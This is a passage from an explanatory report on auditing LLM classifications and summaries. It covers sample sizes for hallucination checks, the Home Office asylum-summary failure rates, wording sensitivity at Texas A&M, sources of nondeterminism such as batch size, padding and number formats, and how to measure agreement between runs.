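At ten minutes per report, checking 299 would take about 50 hours, which is a lot of work for a small team but far less than reading the whole catalogue. The check may also fail to show that the rate is below 1%. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 299 would be clean only 22% of the time. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding reports and stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

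The precision of the estimate depends on the number of reports in the sample, and hardly at all on their share of the corpus as long as that share is small. Verbeken and colleagues recommend that other institutions also check about 1%. A college with 1,000 courses would then read 10 reports, and if none contained a hallucination, the upper bound on its hallucination rate would be 26%. An agency with 100,000 documents would read 1,000, and the same result would give an upper bound just below 0.3%.

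### Errors that reviewers miss

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every hallucination. After forty reports about similar courses, a tired reviewer can easily overlook an invented reading journal. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of the hallucinated reports and raise no false alarms, the true rate is the observed rate divided by $s$.

The institution can measure $s$ by planting errors. Suppose it inserts one false claim into each of 20 clean reports and mixes them into the pile without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers find 14 of the 20, their detection rate is 70%. If they also find hallucinations in 6 of 300 real reports, the observed rate is 2% and the corrected rate is 2%/0.7, or about 2.9%. With only 20 planted errors, the interval for the detection rate runs from 48% to 85%, and that uncertainty alone leaves the corrected rate anywhere between 2.3% and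 4.2%. Staff must also remove the planted claims before the emails go out.

When reviewers find nothing, dividing the observed rate by 0.7 still gives zero, so the correction is applied to the upper bound instead. With a detection rate of 70%, VUB's bound would rise from 6.2% to 8.8%, and it would take 427 reports in which reviewers found nothing to put the rate below 1%.

The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer will probably notice a planted error that says a paper is worth 140% of the mark. Hagar and colleagues warn that errors of interpretation are harder to catch than wrong names or dates, because they sound plausible and fit what the reader expects. If all the planted errors are wrong numbers and most of the real ones are subtle exaggerations, the measured detection rate will be too high and the corrected hallucination rate will be too low.

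Two reviewers who work separately can provide another estimate without planted errors. Suppose the first finds 8 hallucinated reports, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's reports, which suggests that the second catches about half of all hallucinations. Since the second found 6, there are probably about 12 in total. Together the reviewers have found 10, so about two remain. This method assumes that the reports one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, some hallucinations are hard for everyone to find, so the estimate will be too low.

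Reviewers can also wrongly flag claims that the sheet supports, particularly when the sheet is long and the support is far from the assessment section. A second person should search the sheet for support before the team counts a flagged claim as a hallucination. This takes little time because reviewers flag few claims.

### Sampling where hallucinations are likely

A stratified sample can show whether hallucinations are more common in reports on sparse sheets. Suppose 684 of the 4,684 sheets are sparse. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 44 of them, but the team could instead check 150 reports on sparse sheets and 150 on other sheets. If it finds 9 hallucinated reports in the first group (6%) and 3 in the second (2%), the weighted estimate for the scan is 2.6%, or about 121 reports. This total is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 300, but the estimate for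 sparse sheets is much more precise. The team could then decide to read every report on a sparse sheet before sending it.

A second model can check the whole corpus by comparing each report with the sheet and listing any claim the sheet doesn't support. This list should not replace the human check, because language models tend to make the same mistakes, as the agreement between models in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests showed. For example, if the second model also tends to assume a weekly seminar, it will not flag an invented one.

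People can audit such a checker by sampling both the reports it flags and those it passes, since reading only the flagged reports would miss any hallucinations in the rest. Suppose it flags 300 of VUB's 4,684 reports. Staff read 100 of these and find real hallucinations in 60, which suggests 180 among all 300. They also read 200 of the 4,384 reports it passed and find a hallucination in one, which suggests another 22. The estimated total is 202 reports, or 4.3%. Most of the uncertainty lies in the reports the checker passed, because one error in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to 2.8%, or about 120 reports.

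### Estimating a rate and approving a batch

Besides estimating a rate, VUB's check helped decide whether thousands of reports were good enough to email. Such a decision needs a rule set before the check starts, such as reading 299 reports and sending the emails only if none contains a hallucination. Under this rule, a batch in which at least 1% of the reports contain a hallucination has at most a 5% chance of being sent.

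The university might find a hallucination rate of 0.5% acceptable, but the rule would block a batch with that rate 78% of the time. Allowing one or two errors in a larger sample would block fewer good batches but require more reading. An approved batch can also contain hallucinated reports. A batch with a rate of 0.2% would contain about nine and would pass 55% of the time.

Verbeken and colleagues do not say how many errors would have stopped the emails. If the rule had been to send them after finding no errors in 47 reports, a batch with errors in 2% of its reports would have passed 39% of the time.

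Correcting the errors found in a sample does not fix the rest of the batch. If reviewers find and correct two hallucinated reports among 47, any hallucinations in the other 4,637 reports remain. The same applies to wrong labels. Verbeken and colleagues write that the team corrected misgraded internships and practical courses during its manual review. If this was the 1% check, about 99% of the misgraded courses would have kept their grades. After finding a pattern of errors, the team would have to either search the whole batch for similar reports or change the prompt, run the model again and check a fresh sample.

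### Asylum summaries at the UK Home Office

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has checked a larger sample of GPT-4o's output, in a setting where a mistake can matter far more. Since April 2026, its asylum caseworkers have used a tool that summarises applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Specialists at the ministry checked 203 of these summaries between April and July and judged that 45 (22%) failed.

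Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, made the figures public in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, after a six-month investigation using parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group found it unclear how the specialists decided that a summary had failed. But *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a ministry reply that gives the criteria. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview.

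The 22% is therefore not a hallucination rate, because a summary with no invented facts could fail for being too vague to help a caseworker, and one with a minor invention could pass if its consistency score stayed above 2. One of the five criteria on the reviewers' form, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth points out that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. A reviewer might still call a summary with a serious omission not useful, but the rule doesn't require it. If an interview summary leaves out an arrest that the applicant described, the caseworker can get the wrong idea of the claim even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

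The specialists passed 139 of the 203 summaries and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. If all 19 had failed, the rate would be 32% instead of 22%. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the original 203. The 22% figure may include some harsh judgements that the second review corrected, so 15% is probably the more cautious estimate.

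Open Rights Group compares these figures with the ministry's pilot in 2024, in which 9% of summaries were inaccurate or lacked information. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, chance would not explain the difference, since the intervals for the first review (17% to 28%) and the second (11% to 20%) are both above 9%. But in the pilot, missing information was a reason to reject a summary in its own right, whereas after the rollout a summary could fail for not being useful. The tool may have become worse in general use, or the specialists may have applied a different standard.

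The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists in the pilot read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed the 9% that were bad. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this result is for summaries that had passed a full inspection. After the rollout, specialists checked only a sample. The pilot's other warning sign was that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey had only 26 usable responses, so 23% was probably six people.

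The ministry checked a random sample of 203 summaries, roughly 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 produced in four months. Critics have objected to that small share, but the sample measures a rate about twice as precisely as VUB's 47 reports, which were a larger share of VUB's total. What happened to the summaries outside the sample is a more serious concern. At a 22% failure rate, more than 15,000 of the 70,000 would have failed the same test. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, but Illingworth found that it had received seven reports in four months. It seems much more likely that caseworkers rarely report the problems they meet than that the sampled summaries were unusually bad.

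Ministers have said that caseworkers still read every document. If so, a bad summary would mostly waste time. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the ministry does not require caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Applicants are often best able to spot an invented or missing fact, but they cannot see the summaries.

The ministry could make its sample much more informative without checking any more summaries. Its reviewers already scored consistency and relevance separately, so it could publish how many of the 203 summaries scored 2 or below on each. The consistency scores would roughly measure factual errors, and the relevance scores would show how often summaries left out something important.

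## Why the same document can receive different grades

If VUB had run GPT-4o on the same course sheet a second time, the new report could have had different sentences and a different grade. There are four possible causes:

| Cause | What differs between the two requests |
|---|---|
| Random word choice | The random draw that picks each token |
| Numerical differences | The rounding errors in the token scores |
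| Changed model | The model that the provider runs under the same name |
| Changed prompt | The text that the model receives along with the document |

Strictly speaking, run-to-run variation is a change in the label when the text, prompt and model stay the same. Only the first two causes fit this definition. If the model or prompt has changed, the institution is using a different grader, even if nobody noticed the change. Each cause also needs its own remedy. For example, lowering the temperature doesn't reverse the effect of a reworded prompt.

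### Reworded questions at Texas A&M

In September 2025, Korry Castillo, the chief strategy officer of the Texas A&M University System, tested the AI tool for the system's course audit by asking how many courses at one of the regional universities discuss feminism. Each time she slightly reworded the question, she got a different number, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune. She told colleagues that either the tool was "learning from my previous queries" or they needed to fine-tune their requests.

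Castillo changed the question each time, so her test shows sensitivity to wording rather than run-to-run variation. Some of that sensitivity may be legitimate. The Tribune does not give her exact questions, but "How many courses discuss feminism?" and "How many courses mention feminism?" have different correct answers. The problem is more serious if two questions that mean the same thing to the staff produce different counts.

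Her first explanation could be partly right. Asking a model a question does not change its weights, but if Castillo asked all her questions in one conversation, the chat tool probably sent the earlier questions and answers along with each new one. Chris Gilliard of the Critical Internet Studies Institute told the Tribune that users can often goad such systems into giving the answer they want by correcting them. An official who keeps rewording a question until the count looks plausible may end up with the count she expected.

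To separate the effect of wording from randomness, Castillo could have asked the question five times with one wording, each in a new conversation, and then done the same with a second wording. Suppose the first wording gives 41, 43, 42, 41 and 42 courses, and the second gives 58, 60, 59, 58 and 59. Randomness then changes the count by one or two courses, and the wording changes it by about 17. The tool should also list the courses it counted, because two counts of 42 can include different courses.

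Castillo told colleagues to prepare for about 20 employees making hundreds of queries each semester. If they each word their own questions, whether the tool flags a course may depend on who is searching. A fixed prompt like VUB's avoids this, although it can still be badly written. Chris Bryan, a vice chancellor of the system, said staff were testing the prompts for repeatability and that people would make any decisions about courses.

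### Random word choice

Even a fixed prompt leaves the random draw. For the invented course with an 80% exam and a 20% essay, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 were 67% for Clear risk, 24% for Potential and 9% for Low. Two requests give the same grade only if both draws land on the same category, which has a probability of

$$0.67^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.51$$

The two grades would therefore differ about half the time. At a temperature of 0.2, where Clear has a probability of 99%, they would differ about 1% of the time.

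Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured the effect of temperature by asking models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. They called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered 53% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but only 11% at 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B dropped only from 98% to 94%, probably because it puts nearly all the probability on one option. But even at 0.3, it consistently gave the wrong answer to 18% of the questions. Both models are old as of late 2026.

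### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot use a temperature of zero. When the temperature is set to zero, software instead picks the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still differ slightly between two requests.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers usually keep more digits, but a language model needs an enormous number of additions to compute one score.

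The order of addition changes because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software splits long sums into parts. The same course sheet might share a batch with two other requests when VUB sends it at night, and with thirty at noon.

A model can give different results for the same input mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) varies with it, according to a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server may give exactly the same result for exactly the same batch, but a customer cannot choose the batch. Another common explanation is that the parallel units of graphics chips can finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of He's article, accepts that this can happen but not that it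 is the main cause. Willison (2025) quotes He's argument that a model's computation usually contains no operations whose result depends on which unit finishes first.

### When a change in scores can change the label

Small changes in the scores are harmless if one label is far enough ahead. Let $z_1$ be the highest score, $z_2$ the second highest, and $\varepsilon$ the largest amount by which any score changes between two requests. In the worst case, the top score falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the lead by $2\varepsilon$. The label therefore cannot change if

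$$z_1 - z_2 > 2\varepsilon$$

The invented course had scores of 2 for Clear, 1 for Potential and 0 for Low, so Clear leads by 1. If no score changes by more than 0.3, Clear still wins even in the worst case, 1.7 to 1.3. If scores can change by 0.6, the label could change, because Clear could fall to 1.4 while Potential rises to 1.6. But both scores might instead rise together, leaving the label the same.

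An institution can calculate the lead if the provider returns the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the lead is the natural logarithm of their ratio, here $\ln(0.67/0.24) \approx 1$. The value of $\varepsilon$ is harder to find. Repeated requests show how much the scores have changed so far, but a later request could produce a larger change.

The condition also assumes that the software always picks the label with the highest score. If it instead draws the label at random at a temperature of 1, the invented course gets two different grades about half the time, even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

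### How one word can change the reasoning

A model that writes its reasoning first picks hundreds of tokens before it reaches the label, and the stability condition must hold for each of them. Suppose the reasoning about the invented course begins "The most important part of the assessment is the", and the top candidates for the next word are "exam", with a score of 4.02, and "essay", with 4.00. The lead is only 0.02, so the condition fails if scores can change by 0.01. After "exam", the model may continue that students are supervised for 80% of the mark and grade the course Low risk. After "essay", it may continue that students write at home without AI rules and choose Potential risk. In either case, the chosen label may be far ahead of the others by then, even though it depended on a near tie a hundred words earlier.

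Longer reasoning gives more opportunities for a token to switch. If each token has a 0.1% chance of switching, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 tokens switches is $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$. The share of labels that change would be smaller, because many switches only replace one phrase with another of the same meaning.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested this on a small scale with GPT-2, an old language model. They generated 128 tokens from each of three prompts, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and changed only the batch size, from 1 to 32. In bf16, a number format that stores each value in 16 bits instead of 32, the outputs for the three prompts first changed at tokens 14, 4 and 9, and between 91 and 119 of the 128 tokens in each output changed. In the 32-bit format, none of the outputs changed.

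VUB's reports began with the grade, so there were few earlier tokens where an error could affect it. The reasons that followed could differ between runs even when the grade stayed the same.

### Tests on 180 small classifiers

In their main experiment, Kasa and colleagues at Amazon trained 180 small classifiers from scratch on tasks such as sorting news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Some were based on GPT-2 and others on BERT, an older type of model that reads text but does not normally write it. They then varied how the computer ran each trained classifier, without changing the classifier or the texts. For the main comparisons, they used only the 158 classifiers that were clearly better than guessing, because one that always gives the same label would look perfectly stable.

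Repeating a computation under identical conditions produced bit-for-bit identical scores, so every reported difference comes from a change in conditions.

Padding had the largest effect. Software adds filler tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts have the same length. Changing the padded length changed about 20% of labels from the GPT-2 classifiers and none from the BERT classifiers, or about 10% on average.

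Padding changed labels because GPT-2 adds a learned set of numbers to each token according to its position, and in these tests the filler came before the text. A text of 100 tokens starts at position 28 if the software pads it to 128 tokens, and at position 156 if it pads it to 256. The classifier therefore receives a different input for the same text, which makes padding more like a changed prompt than a rounding error. Kasa and colleagues trained and ran GPT-2 classifiers that numbered only the real tokens, and found that none of 25,986 labels changed. After they restored the old numbering, 5,769 labels changed.

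Padding sometimes changed the label even when the lead was large. Among predictions with a lead of at least 4, padding changed 363 of about 121,000 labels, while using a different number format or different hardware changed none of 3.65 million. This is consistent with the stability condition, because padding often moved scores by several points.

The effect of batch size depended on the number format. With 32 bits, changing the batch size changed none of 226,104 labels and hardly moved the probabilities. With bf16, which keeps only two to three decimal digits, it moved the probabilities for one text by 56.7 percentage points, but the label stayed the same. With several categories, the top one can fall from 97% to 40% and still be the most likely if four others rise to 15% each.

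Such a change would matter to an institution that ranks documents by score or acts when a score crosses a threshold. For example, if a university writes only to courses with a Clear risk probability above 90%, it would not write to the course whose probability fell from 97% to 40%. In the study, switching from 32 bits to bf16 replaced about 13% of the texts in the top 1% of the rankings.

An even more compact format, 8-bit integers, let the other documents in a batch influence the result. The software converted the model's intermediate values to integers using a scale calculated from the whole batch. For one kind of GPT-2 classifier, replacing only the other texts in batches of 256 changed 14 of 384 labels (3.6%). With this format, shuffling the order of a catalogue could change a course's grade. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect.

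The number of categories may matter too, because with more categories the top one usually has a smaller lead. With bf16, changing the batch size altered 2 of 64 labels in a two-category task and 4 or 5 of 64 in a five-category task. These counts are too small to show much on their own, but they fit the stability condition.

### Which results apply to hosted models

The stability condition is a mathematical result, so it also applies to GPT-4o or a 2026 model if the model always picks the highest-scoring option. Rounding and batch size can affect hosted models in the same way. Kasa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues in which repeated requests to hosted models gave different answers, even with settings that should have kept the answers the same.

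The 10% figure for padding does not apply to many newer models, which represent positions by the distance between tokens, so shifting the whole text makes no difference. Kasa and colleagues tested two of these models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, and padding changed none of the 29,463 labels for either one. A provider could still make other mistakes with padding, such as reading the result from the wrong position.

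The 56.7 points are also not an estimate for hosted models, because the study tested neither hosted models nor models that sort documents by following a written prompt. Providers may also use different number formats, chips and software. Some of the largest effects occurred in classifiers that compare how probable the entire text is under each label, which is not how GPT-4o grades. In one comparison, switching from 32-bit numbers on a graphics chip to 8-bit numbers on an ordinary processor changed about 5.6% of labels for these classifiers and about 2% for those that predict the label directly. The effect could be larger in hosted models that reason before they answer, because they process far more tokens than any of these classifiers.

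A model's output is exactly repeatable under identical conditions, but this is of little use to customers, who cannot make the server process the same text in the same way each time. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep those conditions the same.

### Deterministic serving and its costs

He's solution, called batch-invariant computation, is to write the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before this change and matched 100% of the time after it. It puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. In the tests by Kasa and colleagues, batch-invariant computation made the scores of all 64 texts identical across batch sizes. It added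 almost no time to single requests but made large batches take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

Batch-invariant computation gives different scores from the ordinary method. With bf16, switching between them changed 2 of 64 labels for the most sensitive classifier, so an institution should switch before a run, not halfway through.

Another option is fixed-shape scheduling, in which the server always processes batches of the same size and fills any empty places with filler. Zhao and colleagues proposed a version of it for language models in 2026. The filler wastes some computation, especially when few requests arrive. Tiny differences in scores may also remain. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, moving a text to another row of a batch of the same shape changed scores by about 0.00001, though it never changed a label.

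Verified recomputation keeps the fast method and repeats part of the work under fixed conditions. For generated text, Gond and colleagues (2026) recomputed the steps at which the two versions disagreed. For classification, Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the labels with a small lead. They set the cutoff on one group of texts and tested it on 1,274 others. Recomputing 286 of these (22%) caught all 44 labels that differed between the fast method and the slow one. With only 44 cases, the method could still miss up to 6.6% of such labels (95% confidence). Recomputing only labels with a small lead also doesn't work when a model reasons first, because the final label can have a large lead after a near tie in the reasoning.

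### Temperature, seeds and snapshots in 2026

Customers of the leading models cannot use these methods, and they can now adjust fewer settings than VUB could with GPT-4o. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the temperature setting and says the models' reasoning is always on. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Such a model's answers to repeated requests can therefore differ because of random sampling as well as rounding errors.

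OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove the temperature and token probability settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, but they can in GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-4o. VUB could therefore use Luna without reasoning, set the temperature to zero and record how much more probable each grade was than the alternatives. It would have to test whether the grades are as accurate as they are with reasoning.

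The example code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Gemini 4 may not accept this setting, so anyone planning to use that model would need to check.

A seed makes the software repeat the same random draws. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 does not mention seeds, and the request settings listed in Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, do not include one. Even a working seed cannot correct for rounding. Suppose the software picks the grade Clear whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of Clear, and the seed always produces 0.6651. If rounding changes that probability from 0.6652 to 0.6650, the document gets a different grade.

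The third cause of changing grades is that a company can put a new model behind an old name. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could send them to a different model later. Anthropic's older short names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", point to the latest dated version. Using a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, prevents these changes.

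An undated name is not always a pointer, though. Starting with Claude 4.6, each of Anthropic's undated names refers to a single fixed version, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name among that model's snapshots and aliases, so customers cannot choose a dated version.

Fixing the model version costs nothing extra, but the software around the model can still change. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling software can cause minor differences in behaviour even when the weights are the same. Providers also retire old versions. Once OpenAI shuts down the two dated versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, its customers will no longer be able to repeat a run that used them.

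## How often grades change between runs, and what agreement between runs shows

Verbeken and colleagues mention that some course sheets got a different grade when they ran the model again, but they don't report how many. They could have estimated a rough rate with little work by running the same prompt twice on a random sample. If 12 of 200 sheets had changed grade, for example, the rate would be 6%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 10%, or roughly 160 to 480 of the 4,684 sheets.

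### Flip rate, unanimity and intraclass correlation

In an invented example, a model grades ten sheets three times with the same prompt, and experts have graded them too. Potential and Low risk are merged into "not Clear":

| Sheet | Experts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 3 | Clear | Clear | Clear | Not Clear |
| 4 | Clear | Clear | Not Clear | Clear |
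| 5 | Clear | Not Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 6 to 9 | Not Clear | Not Clear | Not Clear | Not Clear |
| 10 | Not Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The flip rate is the share of documents whose label differs between two runs. The labels for sheets 4 and 5 changed between runs 1 and 2, so the flip rate is 20%. It is also 20% for the other two pairs of runs.

Unanimity is the share of documents that get the same label in every run, here seven out of ten. It falls as the number of runs grows, because each run is another chance for a label to change. If a sheet has a 90% chance of being graded Clear on each run, its grades will not all match 18% of the time over two runs, 41% over five and 65% over ten. Unanimity figures from five runs and ten runs therefore can't be compared directly.

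The intraclass correlation measures how strongly repeated grades of one document resemble each other. It is 1 if every document always gets the same grade, and about 0 if two grades of the same document are no more alike than grades of two different documents. For two categories it is approximately

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{f}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $f$ is the average flip rate and $p$ is the share of all labels that are Clear. The denominator is the chance that two labels picked at random from the whole table differ. Half of the 30 labels are Clear, so the correlation is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$. (Statistical software would give 0.63, because it adjusts for the small number of sheets.) Like kappa, the correlation depends on how common each category is. A flip rate of 10% gives 0.8 when half the labels are Clear but only 0.44 when 90% are.

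Despite these changes, every run matched the experts on eight sheets and put five sheets in Clear risk, which is the true number. A university that compared only accuracy or totals would see no difference between the three runs. That may be good enough for its statistics, but whether the lecturers responsible for sheets 3, 4 and 5 got a warning would depend on which run the university used.

### Measured rates at temperature zero

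*Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on financial news, including GPT-4o, the model VUB used. Each model read 1,350 articles five times, each time labelling them as positive or negative for the company's share price. GPT-4o gave the same label all five times for 92.3% of the articles. Most models were between 88% and 98%, and the lowest, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, reached 76.2%. Answers outside the two categories, such as "neutral", lowered a model's percentage, which partly explains some of the lower figures.

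The published details are enough to calculate GPT-4o's flip rate, the share of labels that differ between two runs. Over five runs, its labels split four to one on 5.1% of the articles and three to two on 2.5%. Five runs make ten pairs, and the labels differ in four of those pairs when the split is four to one and in six when it is three to two. The flip rate is therefore about $0.051 \times 0.4 + 0.025 \times 0.6 \approx 3.5\%$. At the same rate, about 165 grades at VUB would change from one run to the next.

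von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, used a task with many more categories. Three models sorted 5,072 German answers to the question of why people take part in a survey into 22 categories, twice each. The intraclass correlations between the two runs ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. This is high, but it is hard to translate into a number of changed labels. An intraclass correlation needs numbers, and categories such as "curiosity" and "dutifulness" have no natural order, so the result can depend on how the categories are numbered.

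Some studies report only whether the scores stay the same. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2026) ran five recent open-weight models five times on samples of websites to recognise government sites, identify the country a site was aimed at and assign topics. The standard deviation of the scores was never above 0.008. The government sample had about 317 websites, so a standard deviation of 0.005 there means that the number of correct labels typically varied by one or two. This is reassuring for researchers who need a stable accuracy figure, but it doesn't show how many websites changed category, because accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change. In the table of ten sheets, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy is zero and the flip rate is 20%.

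### Why some studies find more changes than others

All three of those studies set the temperature to zero. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models classify app updates and product reviews three times at each of several temperatures. For app updates, the consistency of Mistral Large across runs fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5. The consistency of GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same range, from 0.970 to 0.968, probably because the model put nearly all the probability on one label for most updates.

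Tichý and colleagues also found that higher temperatures generally reduced agreement between runs, but accuracy did not always fall. Random changes can correct wrong labels as well as introduce errors, so accuracy can stay about the same even when many labels change.

Consistency also depends on the task. On product reviews, Mistral Large's consistency started lower, at 0.911, and fell much further, to 0.611. Each review could belong to several of nine categories, so two runs had more ways to differ. The labels for the German survey answers were stable even though there were 22 categories, probably because most answers were short and gave a single reason.

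Measured agreement also depends heavily on whether a study counts small changes. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), models predicted people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. Predictions from GPT-4.1 mini and a customised GPT-4.1 matched exactly in 47% of cases but were within one point in 97%. For VUB, a change from Clear to Potential risk is less serious than one from Clear to Low, but a single flip rate counts both equally.

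An overall rate can also look good because most documents are easy to grade. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a small Llama model look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in incident logs from a UK police force. The model graded each of 3,850 pieces of text five times for each problem, at a temperature of 0.7, as no evidence, weak, moderate or strong.

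In about 85% of cases the most frequent grade was "no evidence", and the vast majority of those cases were unanimous. Where "strong" was the most frequent grade, only about half to two-thirds of cases were unanimous. "Moderate" was the least stable grade and very rare, with 84 cases out of 15,400. Relins and Birks concluded that the model couldn't reliably separate weak from moderate evidence, and replaced the four grades with three.

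Suppose that all runs agreed on 98% of the "no evidence" cases and on half of the cases with some evidence. Overall unanimity would then be about 91%, which would hide how unstable the grades were in the second group. An institution should therefore report the flip rate separately for each grade. At VUB, the middle grade, Potential risk, is the obvious one to check.

Models also differ in consistency, and size alone doesn't explain why. At temperature zero, Megahed and colleagues found similar consistency for the larger and smaller models of most companies. The exception was DeepSeek, whose two reasoning models differed from each other and were also the least stable. Their instability fits the explanation that long reasoning gives small variations more chances to change the label. At a temperature of 1, size seems to matter more, judging by the two Llama models that Pinhanez and colleagues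 tested.

VUB used the default temperature, had three grades and included many borderline sheets, so its flip rate could easily have been higher than the 3.5% for GPT-4o on financial news.

### Why the same grade twice is not evidence that it is right

The model wrongly graded sheet 10 as Clear in all three runs. Errors such as a bad rule in the prompt or a field that the script dropped are the same in every run. Running the model again only tests whether the grade changes with things that vary between runs, such as random sampling and rounding.

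Five of the models in the news test show how little unanimity reveals about accuracy. Besides comparing the models' labels with those of the news service that supplied the articles, Megahed and colleagues checked whether each share had actually done better or worse than the market on the next trading day:

| Model | Same label in all five runs | Matched the news service | Right about the share price |
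|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 82% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.6% | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 79% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 76.2% | 78% | 51% |

Gemma 3 27B's labels were almost perfectly repeatable, but they predicted share prices hardly better than chance. This is mostly not due to the model, because prices move for many reasons that are not in the article, and traders may already have reacted to the news. The comparison with the news service is also imperfect, because the service assigns its labels by looking for keywords in the title and subtitle. An institution that saw only the first column would not know how well the labels predicted prices or matched the news service's labels, or why those comparisons are limited.

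In the German survey study, Mistral NeMo gave identical labels in both runs with every prompt, but it was much less accurate than GPT-4o, whose labels changed slightly. A team choosing between the two by repeatability would have chosen the less accurate model.

In the police study, the model sometimes repeated the same mistake across runs. Relins and Birks reviewed 34 pieces of text that the model had classified as strong evidence of substance misuse, which required at least three "strong" grades in five runs. They rejected or downgraded 18 of them. The model had often taken a single instance of drug use as a sign of a long-term problem, or confused alcohol with illegal drugs. The same rule worked much better for mental ill health, where they agreed with all 57 strong classifications.

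A model that gives consistent labels when asked the same way can still change them when asked differently. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of several task designs. The labels were repeatable within each design, but the variation between designs reached 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for people.

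Adding other models or prompts helps only if they make different mistakes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that combinations of model and prompt may have correlated errors, so treating them as independent raters can be misleading. For example, the models Rao and Callison-Burch tested mostly shared Jev's most confident errors.

### How much ten runs are worth

Repeated runs do contain some information, and Zhang and Martinez (2026) measured how much in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They gave seven open-weight models (1 to 32 billion parameters) a question, a reference answer and another response, and asked each model whether the response agreed with the reference. Many correct responses were written differently from the reference, for example as an equivalent formula, so comparing the text was not enough.

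Seven models judged 250 responses, of which 150 came from a balanced test set, where about half were correct, and 100 came from a harder one, where about a quarter were. Each model judged every response ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. At least two people had labelled each response, and a third had settled disagreements.

Zhang and Martinez calculated the intraclass correlation separately among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. Within each group, a high correlation means that the judge keeps making errors on the same responses. An ordinary correlation across all the responses would not show this, because even a perfect judge, which always accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones, would have a correlation of 1 simply because the responses differ.

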